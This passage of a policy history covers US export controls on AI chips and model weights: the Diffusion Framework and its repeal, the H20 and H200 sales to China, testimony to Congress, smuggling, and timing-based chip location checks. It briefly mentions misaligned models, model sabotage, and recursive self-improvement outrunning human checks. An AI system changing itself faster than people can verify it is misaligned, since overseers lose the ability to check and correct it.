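Companies based in the United States or an allied country could also apply for a worldwide version of trusted status. A company with this status could put no more than 25% of its computing power in countries outside the allied group and no more than 7% in any one of them. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud provider with a million H100s, for example, could have placed up to 250,000 in the middle group, with no more than 70,000 of those in the Emirates.

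In return, a trusted operator accepted long and rather specific security conditions:

- Its data centres had to meet the standard that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside auditor had to confirm this every year.
- The rooms that housed the servers could have no windows, and the site needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an alarm system with a response time of 15 minutes.
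- The operator had to keep people who had worked for the Chinese government, its military or its intelligence services away from the machines.
- It had to get rid of any dependence on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment.
- Twice a year, it had to tell BIS how many chips it had and where they were.

An operator with national status also had to show that it had a way to prove its chips had not left the country. The regulation suggested timing messages between the data centre and secure servers nearby. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply cannot have come from far away.

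The condition about Chinese equipment turned the G42 bargain into a general policy. Raimondo's side got a way to supply the Gulf, and the officials who feared leaks got a list of requirements the Gulf would have to meet first. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* described the rule as a careful attempt to balance several variables, many of them competing, and called it perhaps "the most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history". Washington was now deciding how many chips each country could have, where they went and how their owners guarded them.

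### The control on model weights

The framework also applied export controls to the weights of AI models, which BIS had never done before, as Sidley's *New U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items* (2025) noted. A company needed a licence to send any other country the unpublished weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS would presume denial when the recipient's headquarters were outside the United States and the allied countries.

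BIS added model weights to the controls because they are easy to copy and send abroad. The control also covered models trained abroad in data centres that used controlled American chips, and it still applied after someone compressed a model or trained it further.

Companies from the allied group could store such weights in most countries without a licence, but only in data centres that met the security conditions. These included keeping the weights on machines that no other organisation used and limiting how fast data could leave through any connection to them. If a connection was fast enough to extract the whole model within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a few well-defined uses, such as answering questions.

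Extracting a 140-gigabyte model over six months means sending out about nine kilobytes a second. A single user reading a chatbot's replies receives far less than that, but a service with thousands of users sends out far more, so most commercial services would have had to meet the stricter condition.

BIS left two large gaps in the rule. It did not restrict the use of a model over the internet, so a customer in Riyadh could still send questions to a model in Virginia. It also exempted models with published weights, so a developer needed a licence to send its weights to a company in Brazil but not to publish them for anyone to download.

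Published models also set the level at which the control began. A closed model was exempt if its training had used fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on common tests. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, this let the threshold rise as developers published better models. If matching the best published model took 2 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 would need no licence, even though it was over the original threshold. Developers anywhere could therefore narrow the American control by publishing better models, including Chinese developers, who publish many of the strongest ones.

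The exemption for publication makes sense if the purpose is to keep an American lead, because there is little point in restricting a model that a rival can download. It makes much less sense if the worry is what a model could do, since a dangerous model is no safer when another is available. The exemption shows that BIS gave more weight to keeping the lead.

### What each side found in it

Even so, the rule came closer to the safety rationale than any earlier chip control. BIS listed several benefits of a staged release, including time for "the development of safety mitigations before the most advanced model weights" and the largest clusters spread around the world. It also warned that AI could help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons, and quoted a presidential memorandum on harm that occurs "even without malicious intent". The 2022 rule contained no comparable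 passages.

The rule would have appealed to anyone who wanted few places to be able to train frontier models, because it would have kept the biggest clusters in the United States and 18 allied countries, or with operators under inspection. It would also have given BIS a regular count of a large share of the world's AI chips, and any later agreement to limit training would need such a count.

The rule did nothing to slow the companies already at the frontier or require them to test their models. A new developer in Paris or Seoul could buy chips almost as freely as one in California. Safety advocates who worried about the number of competitors had reason to want limits on allies too, but nobody in government was proposing them.

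China hawks who liked the rule mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting controlled chips through other countries. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had bought such chips through subsidiaries abroad. Hawks could also like the requirement that American companies keep half of their computing power at home, which would have stopped the companies from moving most of it abroad for cheap Gulf electricity.

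Other hawks thought the rule would push friendly countries to buy from China. Raimondo had made this argument in 2024, and it was now used against a rule from her own department. A government that was given a quota when its neighbour had none might decide that American supply was unreliable and that a Chinese supplier would at least be willing to sell to it. The strength of this objection depended, as before, on how soon Huawei would have chips to spare. The trusted-operator route weakened it further, because a government willing to meet the conditions could host far more than 50,000 chips, though leaders who followed only the headlines would have seen their country's group and not this option.

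### Who backed it and who fought it

The most prominent supporters in Congress were the leaders of the House select committee on China. John Moolenaar, its Republican chairman, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, wrote to the Commerce Department before the rule came out to urge it to go ahead, according to Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025). Krishnamoorthi talked about China's military modernisation and its persecution of the Uyghurs. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, wanted to stop the Chinese Communist Party from smuggling or stealing American technology, and neither he nor Krishnamoorthi mentioned loss of control of AI.

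Anthropic also publicly supported the framework at the end of April 2025. It asked BIS to lower the threshold for small orders, because it thought the existing one would help smugglers, and to let middle-group countries with strong security obtain more chips through agreements. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, which Jason Matheny now ran, had written about the rule in broadly sympathetic terms in January.

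The opposition was just as bipartisan. The two leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell, had warned the Biden administration against "draconian restrictions" that would cede ground to China. Nvidia said the rule would "only weaken America's global competitiveness". Oracle, which rents out computing power around the world, complained that the rule would hand much of the market to Chinese companies.

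In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to drop the numerical limits on the middle group of countries and keep the security standards. The request suited Microsoft, which could meet those standards more easily than most of its competitors, but it shows that a company could oppose the limits without opposing the protection of chips and weights.

Europeans were angry that the rule ranked some NATO members below others, putting limits on Poland and Estonia but not on Germany and France. Semafor quoted one European official's reaction as "W.T.F." The division also fitted badly with the European Union's single market, in which a German company can normally ship a server to Warsaw as easily as to Munich. With the MATCH Act, Washington would again press allied governments, this time over their exports of chipmaking tools.

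### The repeal and the Gulf deals

Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS told Semafor in January that he thought the Trump team was unlikely to repeal the framework fully. This was a reasonable guess because the president's circle included many China hawks, but it was wrong.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Kessler promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries.

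On the same day, BIS warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips and of letting American chips train Chinese models. It presented the repeal and the warnings together as a way of strengthening the controls. The administration was dropping the limits on the middle group and offering the hawks tougher language about China in exchange.

Trump was in Riyadh that day. Over the following week he announced large AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, including a plan for a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with G42 as a partner. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. Under the old rule, even with government assurances, the whole country could have bought the equivalent of only 100,000 H100s over three years, although trusted operators could have brought in many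 more. Sales were slower than the announcements suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to about 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for G42 and the same number for Humain, a Saudi state-backed company.

The administration defended the deals on hawkish grounds. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that countries unable to buy American chips would turn to Huawei. Raimondo's side had made the same argument about G42. Other hawks were unhappy. Moolenaar, who had pressed for the framework, said that the Chinese Communist Party was looking for indirect access to American technology and that such deals needed verifiable guardrails. Bloomberg also reported a rift with China hawks inside the administration.

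Anthropic opposed large training clusters in the Gulf. In a memo to staff that leaked in July 2025, Dario Amodei based this opposition more on the danger of giving authoritarian governments a hold over the AI supply chain than on accidents or the number of developers. A China hawk could have made the same argument. He also explained in the memo why Anthropic would nevertheless accept investment from the Gulf.

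The new bargain also changed what Washington asked for. Under the framework, a country that wanted more chips had to offer security assurances, inspection and a break with Chinese suppliers. Security terms remained, but according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, licences for the Emirates required the country to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. This matters to anyone who hopes to trade access to chips for restraint in AI development, because a government can use that leverage only once with each buyer, and the Trump administration was using it to obtain investment.

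In 2026 the Commerce Department discussed applying this approach generally. The proposal would have required pre-authorisation for more than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, even in the 18 allied countries, and investment in the United States for clusters of 200,000 or more. When journalists compared this to the Biden rule, the department replied that it would not return to a policy it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". Tom's Hardware thought some of the proposed terms would be more burdensome than the old ones.

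### Where the split ran

The dispute over the framework was mainly among China hawks. Raimondo, Sacks, Cruz and Nvidia said that supplying friendly countries with chips would beat China, while Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi and Sobolik said that limiting those countries' supply would. They disagreed about how many chips would leak and how good Huawei was, and the answer to either question could in principle have settled the dispute. Very few of the public arguments on either side depended on whether more frontier developers would make a catastrophe more likely.

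Most safety advocates who took part were on the same side, but not all of them supported worldwide limits. The AI workload expert who had advised the government on the original controls had already warned that whoever administered such limits could abuse them. His objection applied directly to the framework, which gave an American agency a say over large AI clusters in nearly every country, though it left allies mostly free.

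The safety advocates did not make the decisions themselves. They got the control on weights, the storage conditions and the time for safety work because some hawks in the Biden administration wanted a worldwide rule for other reasons. When the hawks around Trump preferred to sell chips, his administration dropped those provisions along with the caps, although critics had attacked them far less. In January, Krishnamoorthi had asked for legislation so that the policy would not change back and forth between administrations.

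BIS took a year and a half to carry out the repeal. Until then, the framework and the control on model weights remained in the regulations, though the control on weights had never required anyone to do anything. A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deleted both, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

That rule restored some limits on non-aligned countries. BIS now requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the stated reason for all five is the risk of chips being diverted to China. Exports to the Emirates also need licences, unless everyone involved in the sale is on a preapproved list. The rule mainly deals with data centres abroad that rent computing power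 to Chinese companies.

Hawks still disagreed about how far to go. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work on the rule and written its text. Agencies rarely describe their own regulations this way, and WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), interprets it as a sign of a split within the government. The administration brought back the part of the framework meant to stop China from getting access to chips indirectly, but not the control on weights or the worldwide limits on large clusters, which safety advocates had most reason to want.

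## Selling weaker chips to China: the H20 and H200 decisions, April 2025 to mid-2026

The Trump administration defended its Gulf deals by arguing that Huawei would supply any country that America turned away. In the summer of 2025 it began applying the same argument to China. China hawks split again, this time over whether selling China weaker chips would keep it dependent or help it catch up. Anthropic, which often warns of catastrophic risk from AI, sided with the hawks who opposed the sales.

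### From a ban to a fee

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The H20 was the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could still buy legally. In July the administration said it would let sales resume. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had personally lobbied Trump, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials said Chinese companies could already get chips as good as the H20. Some of their colleagues privately objected, according to Egypt's Shorouk News, citing Bloomberg. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales.

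On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. American law bars taxes on exports, so officials planned to route the chips, which are mostly made in Taiwan, through the United States. The government could then screen them and collect its share as an import tariff, as Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify* explained. Trump kept the ban on Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips.

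BIS turned the announcement into a rule on 13 January 2026, moving the H200 and AMD's MI325X to case-by-case review. An applicant had to show that its exports would not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers, and that the Chinese buyer had procedures for screening its own customers.

Nearly a year later, Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told members of Congress that the Commerce Department had sent Nvidia its proposed conditions, and that Nvidia had passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese companies. Teter then presented the companies' position on a call with US agencies, at the request of BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, which relied on a House committee's summary, reported that it was unclear whether the department adopted any of the companies' changes. The conditions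 were supposed to limit how these same companies used the chips, though regulators often consult the companies they regulate.

### Arithmetic and memory

The H200 can do nearly seven times as much arithmetic per second as the H20, but it reads its memory only 20% faster. The table uses Nvidia's published memory figures for the H100 and H200, and analysts' usual figures for the H20.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Memory (GB) |
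|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 96 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 80 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 141 |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its own memory. A chatbot writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights again. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights stored at one byte each, or 70 gigabytes. An H20 serving one user can read them 57 times a second:

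4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens a second

The H100 manages 48 tokens a second and the H200 about 69. The arithmetic takes far less time. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 140 billion operations, and an H20 could do that more than 1,000 times a second. Its arithmetic units therefore sit idle about 95% of the time, which is why a chip with a low TPP can beat the H100 at this job.

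The advantage is smaller in a real data centre. Companies serve many users at once, and a single reading of the weights helps to answer all of them, so arithmetic speed matters more. It also matters more when a user submits a long document. On arithmetic alone, the H100 is 3.3 to 6.7 times faster than the H20, depending on the number format, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*.

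Training a large model from scratch depends much more on arithmetic. The July decision therefore mainly helped China run models, while the December one would have helped it train them too. But running and training overlap, because developers now improve a model by having it attempt huge numbers of problems and reinforcing the methods that work, and generating those attempts is the same work as answering users. John Moolenaar of the House select committee on China also cited reports that the Chinese internet company Tencent had trained a large model on H20s.

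### The case for selling

Huang, Lutnick and David Sacks all presented the sales as a way of beating China. They made three claims.

The most distinctive argument for the sales was that they would keep China dependent on American technology. Programmers write software for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, and moving to another company's chips means rewriting much of that work. As long as Chinese developers stay with CUDA, Huawei has fewer customers to find faults in its software and build on it. Lutnick told CNBC that the United States should sell the Chinese enough for their developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Huang told Trump that it was better for China to depend on American chips than to have none.

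Supporters of the sales also said that they would slow Huawei. Sacks argued that keeping Nvidia out of China gave Huawei a protected home market, which it could use to grow and then compete abroad. Trump similarly justified the H200 decision by saying it would reduce demand for Chinese chips, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025).

They also said revenue from China would pay for research that keeps American companies ahead. Huang added that the Chinese military would avoid American chips for its own security.

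Moolenaar accepted part of this reasoning. In his July 2025 letter to Lutnick he opposed selling the H20, which he said far outperformed anything Chinese companies could make. But he proposed that BIS stop measuring exports against American chips and set the limit just above the best chip China could produce in quantity. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei without giving Chinese developers much they couldn't get at home. This limit would rise whenever Huawei's chips improved, whereas the fixed 2022 threshold was meant to hurt China more every year. Someone worried about the number of frontier developers would have little reason to prefer Moolenaar's limit.

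### The replies

Gregory Allen of CSIS, who used to direct strategy at the Pentagon's AI centre, answered two of these arguments in Senate subcommittee testimony six days before Trump's H200 announcement. *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen 2025) compares selling the chips to offering China American nuclear submarines. China would buy them, copy them and go on paying its own shipyards to build more. The sales would bring in revenue and might reduce Chinese investment for a while, but nobody would think they strengthened America's lead.

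The submarine comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks revenue settles the question, but it leaves out software. Selling chips, unlike selling submarines, can make many programmers dependent on the seller's software. Chinese developers do prefer Nvidia's CUDA software, which is a large part of why the H20 sold so well.

Allen's historical evidence bears more directly on dependence. China came to dominate solar panels and electric cars although Washington never restricted either. Tesla helped China's electric car industry by training Chinese suppliers that now also sell to Tesla's competitors. In 2019, when no significant US controls applied to the Chinese memory maker YMTC, the company assigned more than 800 people, some from its suppliers, to replacing American technology. Allen concluded that no American policy would persuade China to stop pursuing self-reliance.

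The YMTC case also counts against the controls, because the company acted out of fear. Washington had cut off the telecoms maker ZTE the year before, and Allen accepts that this deeply impressed Chinese leaders and made them want home-made chips more. He replies that wanting an industry is different from being able to build one. The case also suggests that resuming sales cannot easily undo the fear. A Chinese company that watched Washington ban the H20 in April and allow it again in July would have had good reason not to depend on either decision.

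The shortage of Chinese chips that had weakened the case for supplying the Gulf also weakens the claim about Huawei. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who has worked on technology policy at the National Security Council, cited an IFP forecast that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips that year, compared with 6.89 million for the United States (Feith 2026). If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's return would take few sales from it and would mostly give Chinese developers more chips. Sacks's argument becomes stronger if Huawei's production catches up with demand, because Huawei would then have to compete for customers.

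Feith also questioned what American companies should be trying to sell, since chips are one layer of an industry that also includes cloud services, models and applications. Chinese cloud companies can use American chips to compete with American cloud companies in other countries, so a larger share of the Chinese chip market could cost America sales elsewhere. Tarun Chhabra, now at Anthropic, had made a similar point to the Senate in December. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) said the only addiction Beijing would accept was other countries' dependence on China. He compared the chip sales to the contest over 5G equipment, in which he said foreign companies had filled China's gaps until its own firms could undercut them.

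American demand for chips was already very high. Allen reported that five American companies expected to spend more than $450 billion on AI in 2026, and that Google's eight-year-old AI chips were fully in use. During a shortage, Nvidia can usually sell the chips it doesn't sell in China to other buyers, so it still earns the money for research.

The sellers' best evidence came from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, who appeared before the House China committee in April 2026. Chan (2026) reported that Chinese companies supplied 41% of China's AI chips in 2025, and that Nvidia had held at least 90% of that market before 2023. He expected Huawei to make 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026 and said their design made it easier to switch from Nvidia's CUDA software. He thought the controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but might speed up Chinese chipmaking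 in the longer term.

Chan's numbers are compatible with Feith's because a Huawei chip is much weaker than a B300. Still, Chan's numbers show that Chinese developers were already becoming less dependent on Nvidia. This gives the sellers a reason to hurry, but it also makes a few more years of sales less likely to restore the old dependence.

### American buyers first

The chip shortage also led to a bipartisan proposal, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company applying for an export licence would have had to certify that American customers had a chance to buy the chips, that it was not leaving their orders waiting, and that it was not offering foreign buyers better terms.

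The act would block exports only while American companies were waiting for chips. Officials would not have to judge how dangerous a chip was or how soon Huawei would match it. Someone who cared only about keeping chips from China would want a limit that lasted longer. But supporters could present the act as help for American universities and start-ups, which is an easier case to make in Congress than one about Huawei's production.

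In 2025 the Senate put the provision into its version of the annual defence bill, to which members try to attach other proposals because it nearly always passes. Nvidia opposed the provision, and negotiators removed it from the final text in early December, within days of Trump's H200 announcement. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) noted that the provision had supporters in both parties.

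BIS's January rule included part of the idea, in the condition about capacity for American customers. BIS could decide for itself whether an applicant had met that condition, and could drop the condition without asking Congress. Meanwhile, House members were drafting the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a say over chip sales to China.

The GAIN AI Act had mixed appeal for safety advocates. It would have made it harder for Chinese companies to train frontier models, which matters to people who want fewer competitors. But it would have sent the same chips to American developers without requiring them to use the chips more carefully.

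### What the witnesses said

The testimony of six witnesses to Congress between December 2025 and June 2026 shows how supporters of the controls presented their case. Chhabra and Allen testified at a Senate hearing on 2 December. The House China committee heard three witnesses on 16 April: Chan; Dmitri Alperovitch, chairman of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank; and Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's agenda. Feith testified on 11 June.

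| Witness | Advice on chips | Main reason | Dangers from AI itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chhabra | Refuse the H200 and anything close to Blackwell | Democracies should lead in AI | Chinese companies publish little about their safety testing |
| Allen | Make self-reliance as costly as possible for China | Chips are America's largest advantage | Not discussed |
| Alperovitch | Grant no licences | Win the race to self-improving AI | Only as a Chinese threat |
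| Chan | Keep controls selective and put more effort elsewhere | China is competing in several races at once | Misuse by criminals and other countries |
| Mahmood | Concentrated on theft | China relies on stolen American technology | Sabotage of American models |
| Feith | Put the limits into law | Keep a lead in computing power | Cyber and biological abilities that China might gain |

Chhabra, Allen, Alperovitch (2026) and Feith argued hardest against selling. All four said that computing power was China's main weakness and expected AI to matter greatly to military power. All except Chhabra cited complaints by Chinese executives as evidence of that weakness. Alperovitch quoted DeepSeek's founder saying that his problem was the embargo on chips and had never been money.

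Chhabra praised the administration for keeping Blackwell chips out of China and asked it to refuse the H200 as well. Alperovitch went further and opposed any licence for an advanced chip. He ridiculed the addiction argument, asking who in 1962 would have sold rockets to Moscow to get the Soviets hooked on American space technology. He also said that Chinese law can compel any company to help the military. If so, the military could benefit from American chips through those companies even if the army itself avoided them, as Huang said it would.

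None of the four gave any of the main safety reasons for the controls: time for testing, fewer frontier developers or help in verifying an agreement.

Chhabra came closest. He raised the risk of misalignment, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its makers did not intend, but in Chinese models. He suggested that America and its allies agree on voluntary standards for trustworthy AI, including testing before release, and expected this to strengthen allied countries' preference for American models. The testing could make models safer, but he presented it to the senators as a way to compete with China.

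Alperovitch said that the first country to reach recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems begin to speed up their own development, might gain a lead that nobody could ever close. Many safety advocates consider this the most dangerous stage, because the systems could change faster than people can check them. If Alperovitch is right, the United States and China both have a strong reason to hurry through it.

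Feith also supported both strict limits on China and what he called light-touch regulation at home. He described Anthropic's Mythos model as a warning of how powerful AI could become in cyber attacks, and expected similar warnings in biology. He concluded that the United States should keep such abilities from adversaries while its own companies innovated aggressively.

Only Chan asked Washington to work with Beijing on safety. He proposed common safety protocols and channels for sharing information about suspicious use, partly because a criminal could avoid detection by splitting a task between an American model and a Chinese one. He was also the least enthusiastic about the controls among the five who discussed them at length. Even he did not suggest trading chips for Chinese cooperation, although some safety advocates value that leverage.

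The witnesses were testifying at hearings about competition with China, so they may have had other reasons that they did not mention. Anthropic makes its safety arguments in many other places. But a member of Congress persuaded by this testimony would have learned why to keep chips from China and almost nothing about how America should use its lead.

### What the government approved and what China received

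While the witnesses were testifying, the Commerce Department was approving sales on a large scale. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records on 19 November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*, they showed that companies had asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs to China since December 2025. The department had approved nearly 880,000 of them by 11 May 2026.

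Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to China's military, and together they account for about 31% of the 879,000 chips approved. Chris McGuire, who helped design the original controls, called that share "astonishing" in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The Commerce Department replied that its January rule had added significant security requirements.

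Even if every approved chip had been an H200, the less powerful of the two models, the total would have been more than 17 times the 50,000 H100s that the AI Diffusion Framework would have allowed a country like India over three years without special arrangements. A B300 does roughly four times as much arithmetic as an H200, so the approved chips would have equaled about 220,000 B300s in computing power, more than the top of the range that Feith cited for Huawei's output in all of 2026.

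A single approval could affect the number of frontier developers. At a third to half of peak speed, Tencent's 150,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in 16 to 23 days, and Alibaba's 75,000 could do so in 31 to 47 days. American developers had already moved beyond that scale, but either company would have had enough chips for serious frontier work.

Hardly any of the approved H200s reached China. Nvidia had hoped to send 40,000 to 80,000 before the Lunar New Year in mid-February. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that a Commerce official told Congress on 24 February that the company had sold none. None had shipped by May, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but were "very few". That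 same week Reuters reported that a unit of ZTE had won approval to buy American AI chips, eight years after Washington cut off its parent company, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. By November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

Along with the American conditions, pressure from Beijing limited sales. Chinese officials had been discouraging purchases since the summer of 2025, when Lutnick's remark about addiction angered them because China had once been forced to import opium. They told developers not to buy the H20, and Phenomenal World reports that the internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips a few weeks later. After the H200 decision, officials summoned Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many they needed. In May 2026 Beijing was still telling its technology companies to wait, according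 to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*, and Huang joined Trump's trip to Beijing to try to break the deadlock.

The dependence argument therefore never got a proper test. It requires Chinese companies to be free to choose the better chip, and the Chinese government took that choice away, largely to avoid the dependence that the sellers hoped to create. Beijing's resistance also protected the American lead from sales that Washington had already approved. Opponents of the sales could not count on that resistance to last, and Feith suspected that the motives behind it were mixed. Some officials in Beijing probably wanted to make Chinese developers use Huawei's chips. Some buyers may have been holding out for Blackwell, and others may not have needed the H200, because they were already getting better chips through smugglers or renting them abroad.

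## Enforcement in 2026: smuggling, chip tracking and offshore rental

Chinese companies that could not get H200s in 2026 could still use advanced American chips by buying smuggled ones, most of them diverted by buyers in permitted countries, or by renting chips in data centres in Malaysia or Indonesia. Diversion was clearly illegal, but most companies thought offshore rental was legal until BIS said in November 2026 that it was not.

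### The size of the leaks

Estimates of smuggling are very rough. In 2025 CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Far fewer appear in court cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department described a ring that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, partly by replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. At about $35,000 a chip, $160 million would buy fewer than 5,000.

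Rented chips are easier to find than smuggled ones, because they sit in buildings with owners and power bills, but it is hard to tell who uses them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand climbed into the top ten importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened. Some of those chips serve local customers and American cloud companies, so import figures set only an upper limit on what Chinese companies rent. Individual deals give a better idea of scale. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that a Shanghai company, INF Tech, had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

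### Megaspeed

The largest known case involves both leaks. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was spun off from the Chinese gaming business 7Road. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, a figure from Bloomberg's review of trade records, and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. At $35,000 a chip, that would be roughly 130,000 chips, more than two and a half times what the AI Diffusion Framework would have allowed a middle-group country over three years.

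American investigators wanted to know whether Megaspeed had smuggled chips into China and who really owned it, according to Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. If it had a Chinese parent company, its purchases could have been illegal even if every chip had stayed in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it.

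The inquiry began in 2024. In May 2025 Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department later took over the criminal side. BIS could have added Megaspeed to the Entity List at any point, since a listing requires only a significant risk to national security, not a conviction. It did so on 23 November 2026, seventeen months after Nvidia stopped selling to the company.

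There are two explanations for the delay, and both may be true. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of American technology controls, cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that the department then held up the listing for months while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for it. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying that Commerce "had the pen", but Trump later backed Lutnick.

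But BIS had not listed any other company since October 2025 either, and Washington had also held off on listing DeepSeek and the Chinese memory maker CXMT, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Neither of those decisions depended on Nvidia's lawyers, so Washington was probably also trying to avoid provoking Beijing. BIS listed Megaspeed only after a scandal linking the company to Nvidia's chief executive had made the delay embarrassing.

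BIS listed six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the same day. One was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which called the decision "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Malaysia's trade ministry said it would tell data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies.

Chris McGuire, the former White House official, thought that BIS had left a loophole when it listed Megaspeed. BIS can add a footnote to a company's listing that applies the foreign direct product rule, which extends the listing to many more goods made abroad. It did this for earlier Chinese buyers of AI chips but not for Megaspeed, whose Nvidia chips come from Taiwan. BIS disagreed, saying that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever it was made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole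 for lower-performance chips* largely agrees with BIS, because another version of the rule already covers advanced AI chips made anywhere. If so, the omission matters mainly for weaker chips that this version doesn't cover.

The listing also did nothing about the 130,000 chips Megaspeed already had. BIS can refuse new shipments, but to locate the existing chips it has to send people to look or have a way for the chips to report their location.

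### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification is a way of asking. It is the kind of timing test that the AI Diffusion Framework suggested to trusted operators, and it depends on the fact that light in an optical fibre covers only about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. The usual proposal works as follows:

1. The manufacturer seals a secret key inside each chip and keeps the matching public key. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already contain such keys, which customers use to confirm that they are dealing with a genuine chip.
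2. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. Only that chip could have produced it, and because the number was random, nobody could have prepared the answer in advance.
5. The landmark repeats the test many times and keeps the fastest reply, since traffic on the network can delay a message but cannot speed it up.

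The signal has to travel both ways, so half the round trip gives the greatest possible distance:

distance ≤ (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

A reply in 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 5 × 200 = 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. Suppose a company in Johor, in southern Malaysia, has declared the chip, and the landmark is in Singapore. That range covers all of peninsular Malaysia and reaches Jakarta. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip cannot be in China. If a smuggler moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, a reply over fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds.

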